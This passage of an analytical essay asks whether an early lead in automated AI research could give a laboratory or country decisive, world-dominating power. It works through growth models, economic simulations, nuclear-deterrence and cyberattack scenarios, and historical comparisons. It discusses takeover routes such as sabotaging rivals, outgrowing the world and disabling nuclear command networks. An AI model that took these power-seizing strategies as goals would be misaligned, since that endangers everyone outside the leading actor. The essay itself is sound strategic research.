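Chan and colleagues give a model of the climb in the supplement to their paper. Let A be the quality of a laboratory's AI software, and let E be its effective research labour, meaning the number of researchers its people and AI systems are worth together. Software then improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. A value below 1 means that each added researcher contributes less than the one before, because they get in one another's way. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as the software improves. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of A^(−β) × E^λ, so with β at 1 and a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of software quality halves the growth rate.

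But the number of researchers does not stay fixed once AI does all the research. If better software halves the computing power that each automated researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many. E is then proportional to A, or E = kA, where k depends on how many chips the laboratory has. Substituting this gives

growth rate = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

The returns to research effort, r, equal λ divided by β. As the software improves, growth speeds up if r is greater than 1, holds steady if r is 1, and slows if r is less than 1.

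Chan and colleagues take their values from Ho and Whitfill, who estimated the returns in three subfields of AI research. The averages are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so r is about 1.4. The exponents differ by 0.39, so each doubling of A makes growth 2^0.39, or 1.31, times as fast, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. Software improvements currently double the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. If the first doubling takes that long, the second takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

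### A race between two laboratories

Suppose two laboratories follow this path with the same number of chips, and neither learns from the other. One starts either 4.5 or three months after the other. The table gives the leader's software quality as a multiple of the follower's. The last two columns repeat the 4.5-month case with lower returns.

| Months since the leader started | Leader's software (start = 1) | Follower 4.5 months behind | Follower 3 months behind | 4.5 months behind, r = 1 | 4.5 months behind, r = 0.8 |
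|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10.6 | 8 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 14.1 | 32 | 5.3 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 16.1 | 128 | 11 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 17.3 | 512 | 29 | 14 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

(The second column applies to the two races with r at about 1.4.)

The lead widens if growth accelerates, as Bostrom predicted. The leader goes from twice as good as the later follower to nearly 30 times as good, with most of the widening in the last three months. With steady growth the ratio stays the same, and with slowing growth it slowly shrinks.

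The follower nevertheless reaches every level exactly 4.5 months after the leader, so the lead measured in months does not widen. The ratio matters more when the two sides' systems compete directly on a given day, as in an attack on a computer network, while the lead in months matters more to somebody waiting for a medicine that either laboratory could design.

The large ratio also disappears if the leader runs out of improvements. Chan and colleagues point out that r must eventually fall below 1, because computing has physical limits. If software can't get more than 512 times as good, the leader reaches that limit after 17.3 months, when it is 29 times ahead. Three months later it is only five times ahead, and after another month and a half the two are level. The leader is more than ten times ahead for only about three and a half months, though that could be long enough to do something irreversible.

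The follower would also trail by less if it could copy the leader's software. If it got all of that software a month late, it would be behind by a factor of 3.3 at the leader's ninth doubling, or 1.4 if the delay were only a week. How fast secrets leak therefore matters at least as much as how fast the leader improves, as Hanson supposed.

A difference in chips can outweigh the head start, so Shulman's concern with hardware seems justified. In this model, a follower with twice the leader's computing power has twice as many researchers at any level of software, and with λ at 1.40 its software improves 2.6 times as fast. If it starts 4.5 months late, it overtakes the leader in less than three months. A follower that starts on the same day with half the leader's chips is behind by a factor of about 170 after 17 months.

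### How far to trust the estimates

All of this depends on numbers that nobody knows well. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r are between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% ranges for the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of those ranges include values of r at which progress would fade.

A value of 1.40 for λ is surprising because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although researchers normally duplicate some of one another's work. Chan and colleagues suggest that the estimates could be too high because laboratories added researchers and computing power over the same period, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from more chips. Some software advances also help only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps much more when there is a lot of computing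 power for training.

Other problems could push the estimates in either direction. Ho and Whitfill counted researchers by counting the people who published in each subfield, which misses people in neighbouring fields whose work helped. They measured the computing needed to train a model to a given level, but the number of automated researchers depends on the computing needed to run it. Chan and colleagues don't know whether the two kinds of efficiency have similar returns.

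The true value could also be higher. Most estimates leave out better scaffolding and improvements developers make after the main training run. They also treat a more capable researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, though perhaps no number of mediocre researchers could replace a genius.

Knowing r would not be enough to predict how far the lead widens, because the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β. If both are half as large as Chan and colleagues assume, r is still about 1.4, but each doubling takes 87% as long as the last instead of 76%. Progress then becomes ten times as fast after 32 months instead of 17, and at month 17 the leader is three times ahead of a follower 4.5 months behind, instead of 29 times. I would treat the 29-fold figure as an example of how acceleration can widen a lead, not as a forecast.

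### The time between rounds

The equation also assumes that every improvement takes effect immediately. In practice, a laboratory improves its researchers in rounds, and the old system keeps doing the research while the laboratory develops and tests a new one. Chan and colleagues refer to Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) for a theoretical discussion of how the time between rounds could affect an explosion.

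A rough calculation with the same exponents suggests the effect could be large. It assumes that the quality of the system in use at the start of each round determines how much progress the laboratory makes in that round.

| Time between rounds | Leader's software after 18 months (start = 1) | Lead over a follower 4.5 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,900 | 80 |
| 1 month | 67 | 6 |
| 3 months | 18 | 3.5 |

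With no delay, software quality in the equation becomes infinite after 19 months. Any fixed delay prevents this, as it does in the speed explosion. Today's long training runs would put the leader in the last row.

A laboratory might move out of that row by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training run, or by making training efficient enough to shorten each run. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either method can go. In this example, a laboratory that updated its researchers every month would, after 18 months, be almost four times as far along as one with the same talent and chips that updated them every three months.

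### Whether the loop already sustains itself

So far the model has assumed that AI does all the research, but today's progress still depends on people and on large purchases of chips each year. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining when AI systems can speed up AI progress without growth in human labour, computing power for training or other outside inputs. An intelligence explosion driven by software alone would need at least self-sustaining acceleration. Citing their analysis, Chan and colleagues report that the productivity gains from automation have not reached this threshold, although newer systems are probably getting close.

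Under full automation, software that is twice as good provides twice the research labour. When people still do part of the work, doubling A adds less. Under the equation and the estimates above, growth accelerates only if each doubling of A raises effective research labour by at least 65%. If an AI twice as good makes the whole research staff only 20% more productive, progress slows unless the company keeps hiring people or buying chips.

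Below the threshold, there is little reason to expect the leader's ratio to grow. Grace observes that as long as most of an AI's improvement comes from the outside world, the rest of the world is presumably improving at a similar pace. At this stage, a company could have the best AI systems for years and keep roughly the same lead. The lead might start to grow quite suddenly once those systems did nearly all the research.

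That could happen soon. Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August. But this share doesn't measure productivity, since the remaining tasks may be the ones that delay everything else.

### When a lead in AI becomes a lead in income

A leader might have an advantage in income as well as in software quality. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for RAND, an American research organisation, Sytsma (2026) asks when a head start in AI becomes a lasting difference in income between two blocs of countries. He defines a decisive economic advantage as one where the leader's gains pay for further gains, until the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance in time to matter.

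His model tracks four gaps between leader and follower. The technology gap is the difference in how good their AI is, and the deployment gap is the difference in how much work AI does across their economies. The other two are in AI hardware and, when investment responds slowly, in ordinary capital such as factories. Each gap tends to close on its own, unless the technology is good enough to improve itself, but the gaps also affect one another. Better AI encourages wider use, wider use provides experience that improves the AI, and higher income pays for more hardware. A shortage of hardware limits how widely the leader can use its AI.

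When hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly, two gaps decide whether the lead grows. Write x for the technology gap and z for the deployment gap, both on a logarithmic scale. After the initial head start is over, they change at these rates:

- change in x = a·x + b·z
- change in z = c·x + d·z

Here a and d measure how each gap affects itself, and a negative value means that the gap closes on its own. Learning from use is b, and extra use from better technology is c. The gaps close if a + d is negative and a × d is greater than b × c. Otherwise they widen.

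Suppose each gap would close at 20% a year on its own, so that a × d is 0.04. If b and c are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the follower catches up. If they are both 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the leader pulls away, even though neither gap would have grown without the other. Sytsma concludes that an intelligence explosion is not necessary for a decisive economic advantage. It is sufficient, however, because it makes a greater than zero. Since d is always negative in his simulations, a × d is then negative, and even very weak feedback between the two gaps makes them widen.

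A hardware shortage makes it harder for the lead to widen, but it can still widen because the leader can spend its extra income on chips. More chips allow wider use, which improves the technology. If the technology and hardware gaps each close at 20% a year, and the effect of income on hardware is 0.05 in Sytsma's units, this loop widens the lead only if b is above 0.6. Slow investment delays the growth of the income gap, but it can't stop the technology gap from growing when hardware is plentiful.

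### Four thousand simulated races

Nobody knows the real values of these quantities, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and simulated 4,000 races over 20 years. The table gives the outcomes when investment responds quickly.

| Length of head start | Follower catches up | Lead widens, but income gap stays below 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 34% | 46% |
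| 6 months | 20% | 27% | 53% |
| 12 months | 21% | 23% | 57% |
| 24 months | 22% | 16% | 62% |

A longer head start makes an extreme outcome more likely but has almost no effect on whether the lead widens. This is because, in the equations, the strength of the feedback determines whether a gap grows or shrinks, while the starting gap affects only its size at a given time. With slow investment, the share of races reaching a hundredfold gap ranges from 39% to 58%. In the races where the lead widens more slowly, the leader is on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

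These shares are not probabilities, because Sytsma drew *a* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which made the technology self-reinforcing by assumption in five-eighths of the races. If *a* is probably negative, hundredfold gaps should be far rarer. Of the 2,024 races that ended in a hundredfold gap, *a* was positive in 1,942. Another 80 came from reinvestment in hardware, and only two from the loop between technology and use. The finding that an explosion is unnecessary therefore holds in the model, but the other routes rarely led to an extreme gap.

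The point on which Hanson and Shulman disagree also affects Sytsma's upper limit of 0.50. He started from estimates of how much automated research would speed up software progress, then assumed that half of that progress counts towards the technology gap and that the leader keeps a quarter of its speed-up after others imitate it. If the leader kept all of it, the limit would be four times as high. Even with a limit of 0.50, races with self-reinforcing technology took about ten years on average to reach a hundredfold income gap, and races without it took longer.

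The model probably exaggerates how far a gap can grow, because in it catching up never gets easier as the follower falls further behind. In reality, a follower with more to copy may improve faster. Sytsma notes that if this effect were added, the gap would level off instead of growing forever, though possibly at a very high value.

He also tested what the follower could do about it. He took races that ended in a hundredfold gap and reran them from the moment the leader became five times as rich, adding one of two policies. The policy he calls full-stack denial combines controls on advanced chips with limits on the leader's supply chains and construction. Ecosystem containment is meant to keep other countries from adopting the leader's AI, for example through technical standards and rules on government purchasing.

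Without self-reinforcing technology, medium-strength denial prevented the hundredfold gap in 68% of cases and strong denial in 93%. Both percentages come from only about 80 races. With self-reinforcing technology, even strong denial prevented the gap in only 12% of cases, and when it failed, it delayed the gap by a little over a year on average. Containment did much worse, succeeding in at most 19% of cases without self-reinforcing technology and less than 1% with it.

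Acting earlier helped most in the races that were hardest to stop. When the technology was self-reinforcing, strong denial prevented the hundredfold gap about a quarter of the time if the follower began well before the fivefold mark, and about half as often if it waited until then. To act that early, a follower would have to impose controls while the leader was only slightly richer, before anyone could be sure the lead would widen.

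## When a lead becomes decisive

A country a hundred times as rich as its rival, as in the most extreme of Sytsma's simulated races, might still be unable to give it orders. The American economy is more than ten times the size of Russia's, but the United States cannot dictate Russian policy, because Russia could answer an attack with nuclear weapons. Premise 5 therefore requires more than wealth or better technology.

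### What counts as decisive

A decisive strategic advantage has to permit complete world domination, which is a very demanding condition. A singleton might follow, which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the main features of its territory, including taxes and borders. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that stays in the background and enforces a few rules. Bostrom also lists the "transcending upload", an uploaded person who becomes superintelligent and takes over the world, the outcome Cortese feared.

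Bostrom thinks a decisive lead could produce a singleton because the leader could use its technology to stop anyone else from catching up. But countries could also form a singleton by agreement, without any of them being far ahead. A leader also might not use a decisive advantage. For example, if a company could dominate the world for six months but spent that time selling software, its rivals would catch up and no singleton would form.

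Most large advantages fall well short of Bostrom's standard. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance" from a "strategic monopoly". A state with subnuclear dominance can subdue its adversaries in many ways, but a nuclear-armed rival can still retaliate. Only a strategic monopoly is decisive in Bostrom's sense, because it removes that threat and leaves rivals at the state's mercy.

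### One country against the rest of the world

In an August 2025 report for Forethought, Tom Davidson asked whether a country could get a decisive strategic advantage just by growing, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years, and two countries that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. AGI could change this by letting software and robots do the work. A country could then use its output to build more of these workers, who would produce more output, so growth would get faster and faster. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

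He illustrates the idea with this equation:

Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t)

Y0 is an economy's output at the start, Y(t) is its output after t years, and k is a constant. The equation follows from assuming that the growth rate is k times current output, so an economy twice as big grows twice as fast. In this table, one bloc starts with 60% of world output and the other with 40%. With k set to 0.0005, they initially grow at 3% and 2% a year.

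| Years | Larger bloc's output | Smaller bloc's output | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

In the equation, the larger bloc's output becomes infinite shortly after year 33, so the equation can describe only the period before growth meets physical limits. By year 30 its output is doubling in under two years. Davidson thinks growth would have to get about that fast for one side to end up with nearly everything, and he finds it plausible that the best possible technology would allow doublings in weeks.

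The smaller bloc follows the same curve 16.7 years later. If the larger bloc reached the limits of technology and did not interfere with its rival, the rival would eventually catch up, as a slower laboratory does when the leader runs out of software improvements.

Davidson argues that countries trading with one another grow together, so the equation applies to trading blocs rather than single countries. If the United States, which produces about a quarter of world output, tried to outgrow everyone alone, other countries with the same AI could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

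He thinks the leader in AI could reach that point. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he says a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The American share is already about a quarter, so it cannot rise eightfold. He presumably means the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

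Even a bloc that large depends on outsiders for some essential goods. Chipmaking, for example, needs machines from the Dutch company ASML, and nobody could quickly reproduce what ASML knows. Davidson imagines the United States cutting off trade after its share of world output has passed half, and every country's output falling to a third. The United States would still produce more than half of the world's remaining output, and it might recover quickly. An economy that doubles every year would recover in about 19 months, and one that doubles every month would take seven weeks. Davidson thinks it more likely that the leader would separate gradually, or use the threat of separation to get a trade deal that preserves its ability to outgrow everyone else.

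This reply works only if everyone loses about equally. If the leader's output fell to a third of its previous level and everyone else's fell only to half, a 60–40 split would become 20–20, and the leader would have given up its advantage. A country that designs the best AI but imports its chips could easily lose more than its rivals.

Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, which is partly why Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades. A government could try to keep new technology at home, but foreign buyers can take a robot apart and learn from it. The leader's own companies would also compete to sell abroad, so the government would have to forbid sales that make the country richer.

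Davidson also expects much of the new manufacturing to happen outside the leading country, because AI's thinking is worth most when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of those are elsewhere. If the United States led, American AI systems might show workers in a German factory how to build better robots with the machines they already had. Those robots would then build the next generation in Germany. If several American companies competed for the work, the German firm might keep most of the profit. He leaves open whether American companies could buy up the world's factories over time, or tell their AI systems not to help foreigners copy anything.

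The last objection is that a bloc that leaves others behind sets a precedent for doing the same to its own members. Suppose 100 people each control 1% of world output, and 51 of them form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who sees this coming might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson replies that people might take the risk anyway, share an ideology that holds them together, use AI to make binding promises, or live under one government that can stop part of the country from breaking away. He finds the shared ideology and the single government most convincing.

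The single government is hard to combine with his answer about trade. The United States and its allies already produce the necessary half of world output but have no common government, and the United States alone produces only a quarter.

Davidson concludes that the leading country, whether the United States or China, probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He does not know whether it would make that effort. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc extending today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power inside the leading country might also try.

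He separately argues that resources in space could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would be far richer than everyone else. A country with 60% of world output might not be able to take more than 60% of these resources, since other countries would understand what was at stake. But even if resources were divided in proportion to output, a country that took 90% of the solar system while it had 90% of world output would keep that share after everyone else had caught up in technology.

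Outgrowing the world is not the same as dominating it, and Davidson deliberately leaves military questions aside. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, which introduces a podcast conversation between him and Will MacAskill, suggests that twice a rival's output could mean 30 years of technological advantage, enough for military dominance. Thirty years is about how long output has recently taken to double. But Davidson puts American output at eight times Britain's, which is three doublings, so by this rule the United States would be 90 years ahead of Britain in weapons, and it is not. The rule can hold only when the extra output comes from better technology rather than from more people.

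### A company without factories

A company with far better software than anyone else but no factories would make a lot of money, yet it would still depend on others for electricity, chips and protection. In the discussion under Grace's guide, Christiano thought it much more likely that somebody would seize a dominant AI firm's assets by force than that the firm would steal everyone else's.

Another reader had argued that such a firm would not need to outproduce everyone if it could overcome the armies that mattered. Christiano replied that even the armies would be out of reach for a long time. A firm with a billion-dollar budget that became 1,000 times as productive would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and at 10,000 times it would have a modest fraction of world output. He allowed for one exception. If AI research suddenly became the most valuable activity in the world, a company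 with 0.01% of the world's resources could then have 90% of them.

Davidson argues that to outgrow the world, a company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get one by automating research before anyone else, and keep it by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its rivals. It would then need more physical capital, such as machines and buildings, than everyone else combined. He puts the rest of the world's physical capital at about $400 trillion, so the company could not buy enough even at $1 trillion a year, and would have to build machines that build more machines.

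Suppose, generously, that the company has $1 trillion of such capital and nine months before a rival catches up in AI. If the capital doubles every month, it doubles nine times and reaches $512 trillion. The table shows what happens at slower rates if the rest of the world's capital stays at $400 trillion.

| Time for capital to double | Capital after nine months | Time to reach $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|
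| 1 month | $512 trillion | 8.6 months |
| 2 months | $23 trillion | 17 months |
| 3 months | $8 trillion | 26 months |
| 1 year | $1.7 trillion | 8.6 years |

Davidson estimates a doubling time of about a year right after AGI, which would leave the company with less than 0.5% of what it needs. Damon Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses government tables of what each industry buys from the others to calculate how fast physical capital could reproduce itself once machines did all the work. In an interview with Forethought, he reports a similar doubling time of roughly a year, even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

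That estimate is for current production methods, but a company with far better minds would presumably invent faster ones. For a similar reason, Davidson now considers fast enough doubling more plausible than he once did. He thinks the calculation should use the AI that exists just after a software-driven intelligence explosion, which would be much more capable than the first AGI.

The company may also have less time if the count starts later. In the earlier example of two laboratories, a follower that started 4.5 months late caught up 4.5 months after the leader's software stopped improving. A company with only 4.5 months would have to double its capital about every 16 days. It would also need its government not to intervene while it acquired enough industry to equip an army. Davidson calls the outcome plausible but unlikely.

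### A cyber lead against a nuclear rival

A state with far better AI hackers than its rivals would not need new factories to use them. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. They count it as subnuclear because the victim could still launch its missiles. To gain a decisive advantage, a state would have to remove its rival's second strike, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

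Luisa Rodriguez lists three ways some theorists think AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. It could help an attacker find and destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks that carry the order to launch, or build much better missile defences.

The attack would have to be almost perfect. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, note that the United States might win an all-out war with China but is unwilling to lose a major city to do it. Suppose a rival has 50 mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. There is still about a 40% chance that at least one survives. To reduce that to 1%, the attacker would need a 99.98% chance of destroying each launcher.

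Hacking the command network might avoid this problem, since exploiting a single flaw could disable every launcher at once. But if the rival had fixed the flaw before the attack, every launcher would still work. Rehearsing on the real network might reveal the plan, so the attacker might have to risk its cities on a method it had never fully tested.

Rivals would also adapt. *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), an article on the news site Fakti about an analysis by Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, warns that states may cut the number of steps needed to launch a counterattack if they think AI could break into their command systems. This would give hackers less to interrupt but make it easier to launch by mistake. LawAI also expects countries that fear losing their deterrent to adopt high-risk strategies to keep it. A large lead in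 cyber operations could therefore make nuclear war more likely without enabling the leading country to win one.

Whether deterrence would hold is disputed. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large enough lead in AI could let a state disarm a nuclear rival without provoking devastating retaliation, which no nuclear power has been able to do for decades. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that AI experts do not know much about nuclear deterrence, and nuclear experts are not always up to date on AI. This is part of why the dispute is hard to judge, and anyone very confident either way probably knows only one of the two fields.

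### A lead of months

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) uses the term "dominance doctrine" for the view that the first to build sufficiently advanced AI will be able to neutralize everyone else's defences easily. On this view, automated research makes the leader's advantage in AI insurmountable. The leader then uses its AI to develop new weapons, and uses those weapons, or the threat of them, to shut down every other AI programme. The doctrine also assumes that the leader can control its AI.

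Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, defends a strong version of this view in *Situational Awareness*. He expects billions of automated scientists and engineers to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. His analogy is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a 20-to-30-year technological lead faced the world's fourth-largest army. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

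Aschenbrenner says that if military technology advances ten times as fast as usual, a lead of two or three years is worth 20 or 30 years of ordinary progress. But he also finds it plausible that, in a rapid intelligence explosion, a lead of "mere months could be decisive". At ten times the usual pace, a three-month lead is worth only two and a half years, and progress would have to be 80 times as fast for it to be worth 20. He thinks months could be enough because they might separate roughly human-level AI from AI that is much better than people, and the better AI might be able to shut down an older military by hacking it.

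The Gulf War is a poor guide to such a short lead. The coalition had already built its weapons and trained people to use them, but a laboratory that jumps 20 years ahead in a few months would have mostly designs. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to produce the weapons quickly, though he admits that nobody knows how much friction there would be.

Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would defeat a nuclear deterrent too, by using better sensors to find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of mouse-sized drones to sabotage them, and thousands of interceptors to shoot down any missiles that got through. The attacker would have to build all of this, and most of it would have to work the first time.

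Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and ask what else this would require. AI would have to improve in an extremely rapid leap. If it improved gradually, other states could develop their own systems and keep up. They could also see well in advance who was going to win, and attack or threaten the leader before it won. The new capability would also have to defeat nuclear retaliation.

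Katzke and Futerman conclude that a state racing for superintelligence faces a dilemma. If its rivals can steal its work, they can keep pace, and if they cannot, they may attack. The state could escape this dilemma only if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, did not know how close it was to superintelligence, or thought they could still win. Katzke and Futerman doubt that such a project could stay secret, because rivals can watch its energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers.

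### Whether rivals could act in time

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to act before anyone gets a strategic monopoly. They argue that the threat of sabotage by rivals deters states from trying to dominate the world with AI. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

The rivals would start with espionage. They could then secretly tamper with training runs or make chips fail more often, as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment programme. If this failed, they could openly attack data centres and power plants, first by hacking and then with missiles. Finally, they could threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leader would struggle to protect itself. Data centres above ground cannot withstand hypersonic missiles, and underground ones take three to five times as long to build.

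The main weakness in this argument is that nuclear deterrence, which stops the leader from conquering its rival, also discourages the rival from bombing the leader's data centres. Katzke and Futerman answer that a rival might expect a limited attack to stay limited, especially if it used hacking or ordinary explosives, and might prefer that risk to permanent insecurity. Secret sabotage is safer, but it would get harder as the leader's AI got better at defending computers. Destroying the leader's chips would also leave its research methods intact, so it could start again once it had replaced the chips.

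Rivals may also have too little time to respond. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that if automated research sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into one year. If a rival government then took six months to notice, agree on a response and carry it out, the leader would have made five years of progress. If the government had prepared its attack in advance and needed only a week, the leader would make about ten weeks of progress. At a hundred times the usual pace, the leader would make almost two years of progress in that week.

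Rivals would know where to look long before this happened, because the data centres take years to build and are visible from space. Knowing when to act would be much harder, because an intelligence explosion driven by software could begin, with no outward change, on chips that had been used to answer customers' questions the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues think spies could still find out, since a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone could expose the messages of most AI companies. They also suggest inspections, perhaps by AI systems that check a site and report only whether it is following the rules. Monthly inspections would be too slow for an explosion at a hundred times the usual pace, because eight years' worth of progress could happen between visits.

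The time the leader needs to build weapons helps the rival. Katzke and Futerman say that any attack would have to come before superintelligence exists, since a state that can still deter the leader afterwards was never at a decisive disadvantage. They assume that the deterrent is lost as soon as superintelligence arrives. If the leader first needs to build a network of ocean sensors or thousands of interceptors, the deterrent could last for months or years longer. The rival could see much of the construction while its missiles still worked.

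A cyberattack on the command network might not require building anything, so it would leave the least time for a response. That makes it the most plausible way for a lead of months to become decisive, but it would have to disable every important part of the network on the first attempt. A rival that expected such an attack could prepare years ahead without matching the leader's AI, for example by keeping some launch systems off any network.

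A longer lead also gives rivals more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman think China might hold back if it believed it could still win the race, but the contest would have to be dangerously close for China to believe that. They cite a war game about such a race in which the runners-up regularly resorted to direct military conflict. A state could therefore provoke an attack by gaining the lead it wanted for safety.

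## What head starts have been worth so far

No company or country has yet had fully automated research to itself, so only parts of the argument about early access can be tested against history. Stock traders have competed on speed alone for about two decades, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, and AI companies now regularly use models that almost nobody else has.

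### Faster trading machines

High-frequency trading is close to a pure contest of speed. The firms' computers react to price changes thousands of times faster than a person could. Everyone sees the same price changes, so a firm can win without knowing or understanding anything its rivals don't.

If an American stock index jumps, offers to sell related shares in London at the old price become too cheap. Traders call these offers stale quotes. Fast firms rush to buy the shares while the sellers rush to withdraw their offers. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so only one firm gets the bargain even if several react at almost the same time. Economists call this latency arbitrage.

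Ordinary market records don't show these races because a firm that arrives too late changes nothing they record. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) instead uses every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including the failed ones, for the 350 largest listed companies on 43 trading days between August and October 2015. The data contain about 2.2 billion messages, with arrival times accurate to a millionth of a second.

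They counted a race when at least two participants tried to act on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market, at almost the same moment, and some succeeded while others failed. A failure was an attempt to take an offer that was already gone, or to cancel one that somebody had already taken. "Almost the same moment" was hard to define, so they also tried windows from 50 millionths of a second to 3 thousandths.

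In the shares of the 100 largest companies, the researchers found about 537 races per company per day, or roughly one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up about 22% of trading volume in these shares, or 44% using the widest time window for defining a race. The average race was worth only about £2, and a fifth lost money, judged by the price one second later.

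Other traders pay for the races indirectly. Anyone who posts an offer risks losing money on it to a faster firm, so everyone offers slightly worse terms. Aquilina and colleagues put the cost at 0.53 hundredths of a percent of the trading that takes place outside races, which is 53 pence on a £10,000 trade. They estimate that eliminating the races would cut what investors pay to trade immediately by 17%. The total at stake was about £60 million a year in Britain and perhaps $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide, though they extrapolated the worldwide figure from nine weeks of data on one exchange.

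The income was concentrated among six firms, which accounted for 82% of the wins but also 87% of the losses because they took part in most of the races. No single firm was far ahead of the others. Nine weeks is too short to show whether the leading group was becoming more dominant, but race profits rose and fell with the amount of trading. The firms had meanwhile become much faster than they were a decade earlier, when they measured their advantage in thousandths of a second.

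*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party's best choice leaves all of them worse off. Suppose two firms share profits of £10 million a year equally, and either can spend £4 million on faster equipment. If only one buys it, that firm takes all the profits and keeps £6 million. If both buy it, they still share the profits equally and keep £1 million each. Each firm is better off buying the equipment whether or not the other does, so both buy it, and each ends up £4 million poorer than if neither had.

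Trading firms can all buy speed from similar suppliers, in the form of microwave links, specialised chips and space next to the exchange's computers. A faster trading machine earns money but doesn't invent the next machine, whereas a mind that can do research might, which is the main reason to doubt that its owner would settle into the same sort of steady income. Trading also rewards tiny leads far more than research does. A firm that reaches an out-of-date quote ten millionths of a second before its rivals can take the whole profit, but a lead that small is worth nothing to someone looking for a better training method.

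An exchange could eliminate the advantage of speed by collecting orders over a short interval and processing them together, which is called a frequent batch auction. Speed is valuable in this market partly because of the exchange's rule for processing messages. No such simple rule change could remove a fast researcher's advantage.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949. For just over four years, the United States alone had the most destructive weapon yet made. That lead looks much more like a decisive strategic advantage than any head start in finance.

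But the country had very few bombs. According to figures the American government later declassified, it had 9 in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in 1948. By the end of 1949 it had about 170, so it added some 70% of that arsenal in roughly the last year of the monopoly. Many of the scientists had gone back to their universities after the war, and technicians needed about two days to assemble a bomb. In 1948 the air force had only around 30 aircraft equipped to drop one.

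In May 1949, a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon assessed a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected as many as 2.7 million deaths and a loss of 30% to 40% of Soviet industrial capacity. Even so, it did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender, and it thought the Soviet army could still advance quickly into parts of Western Europe.

While only the United States had atomic bombs, the Soviet government still tightened its control of Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin from June 1948 to May 1949. The United States supplied the city by air and sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but they were not of the type that could carry atomic weapons.

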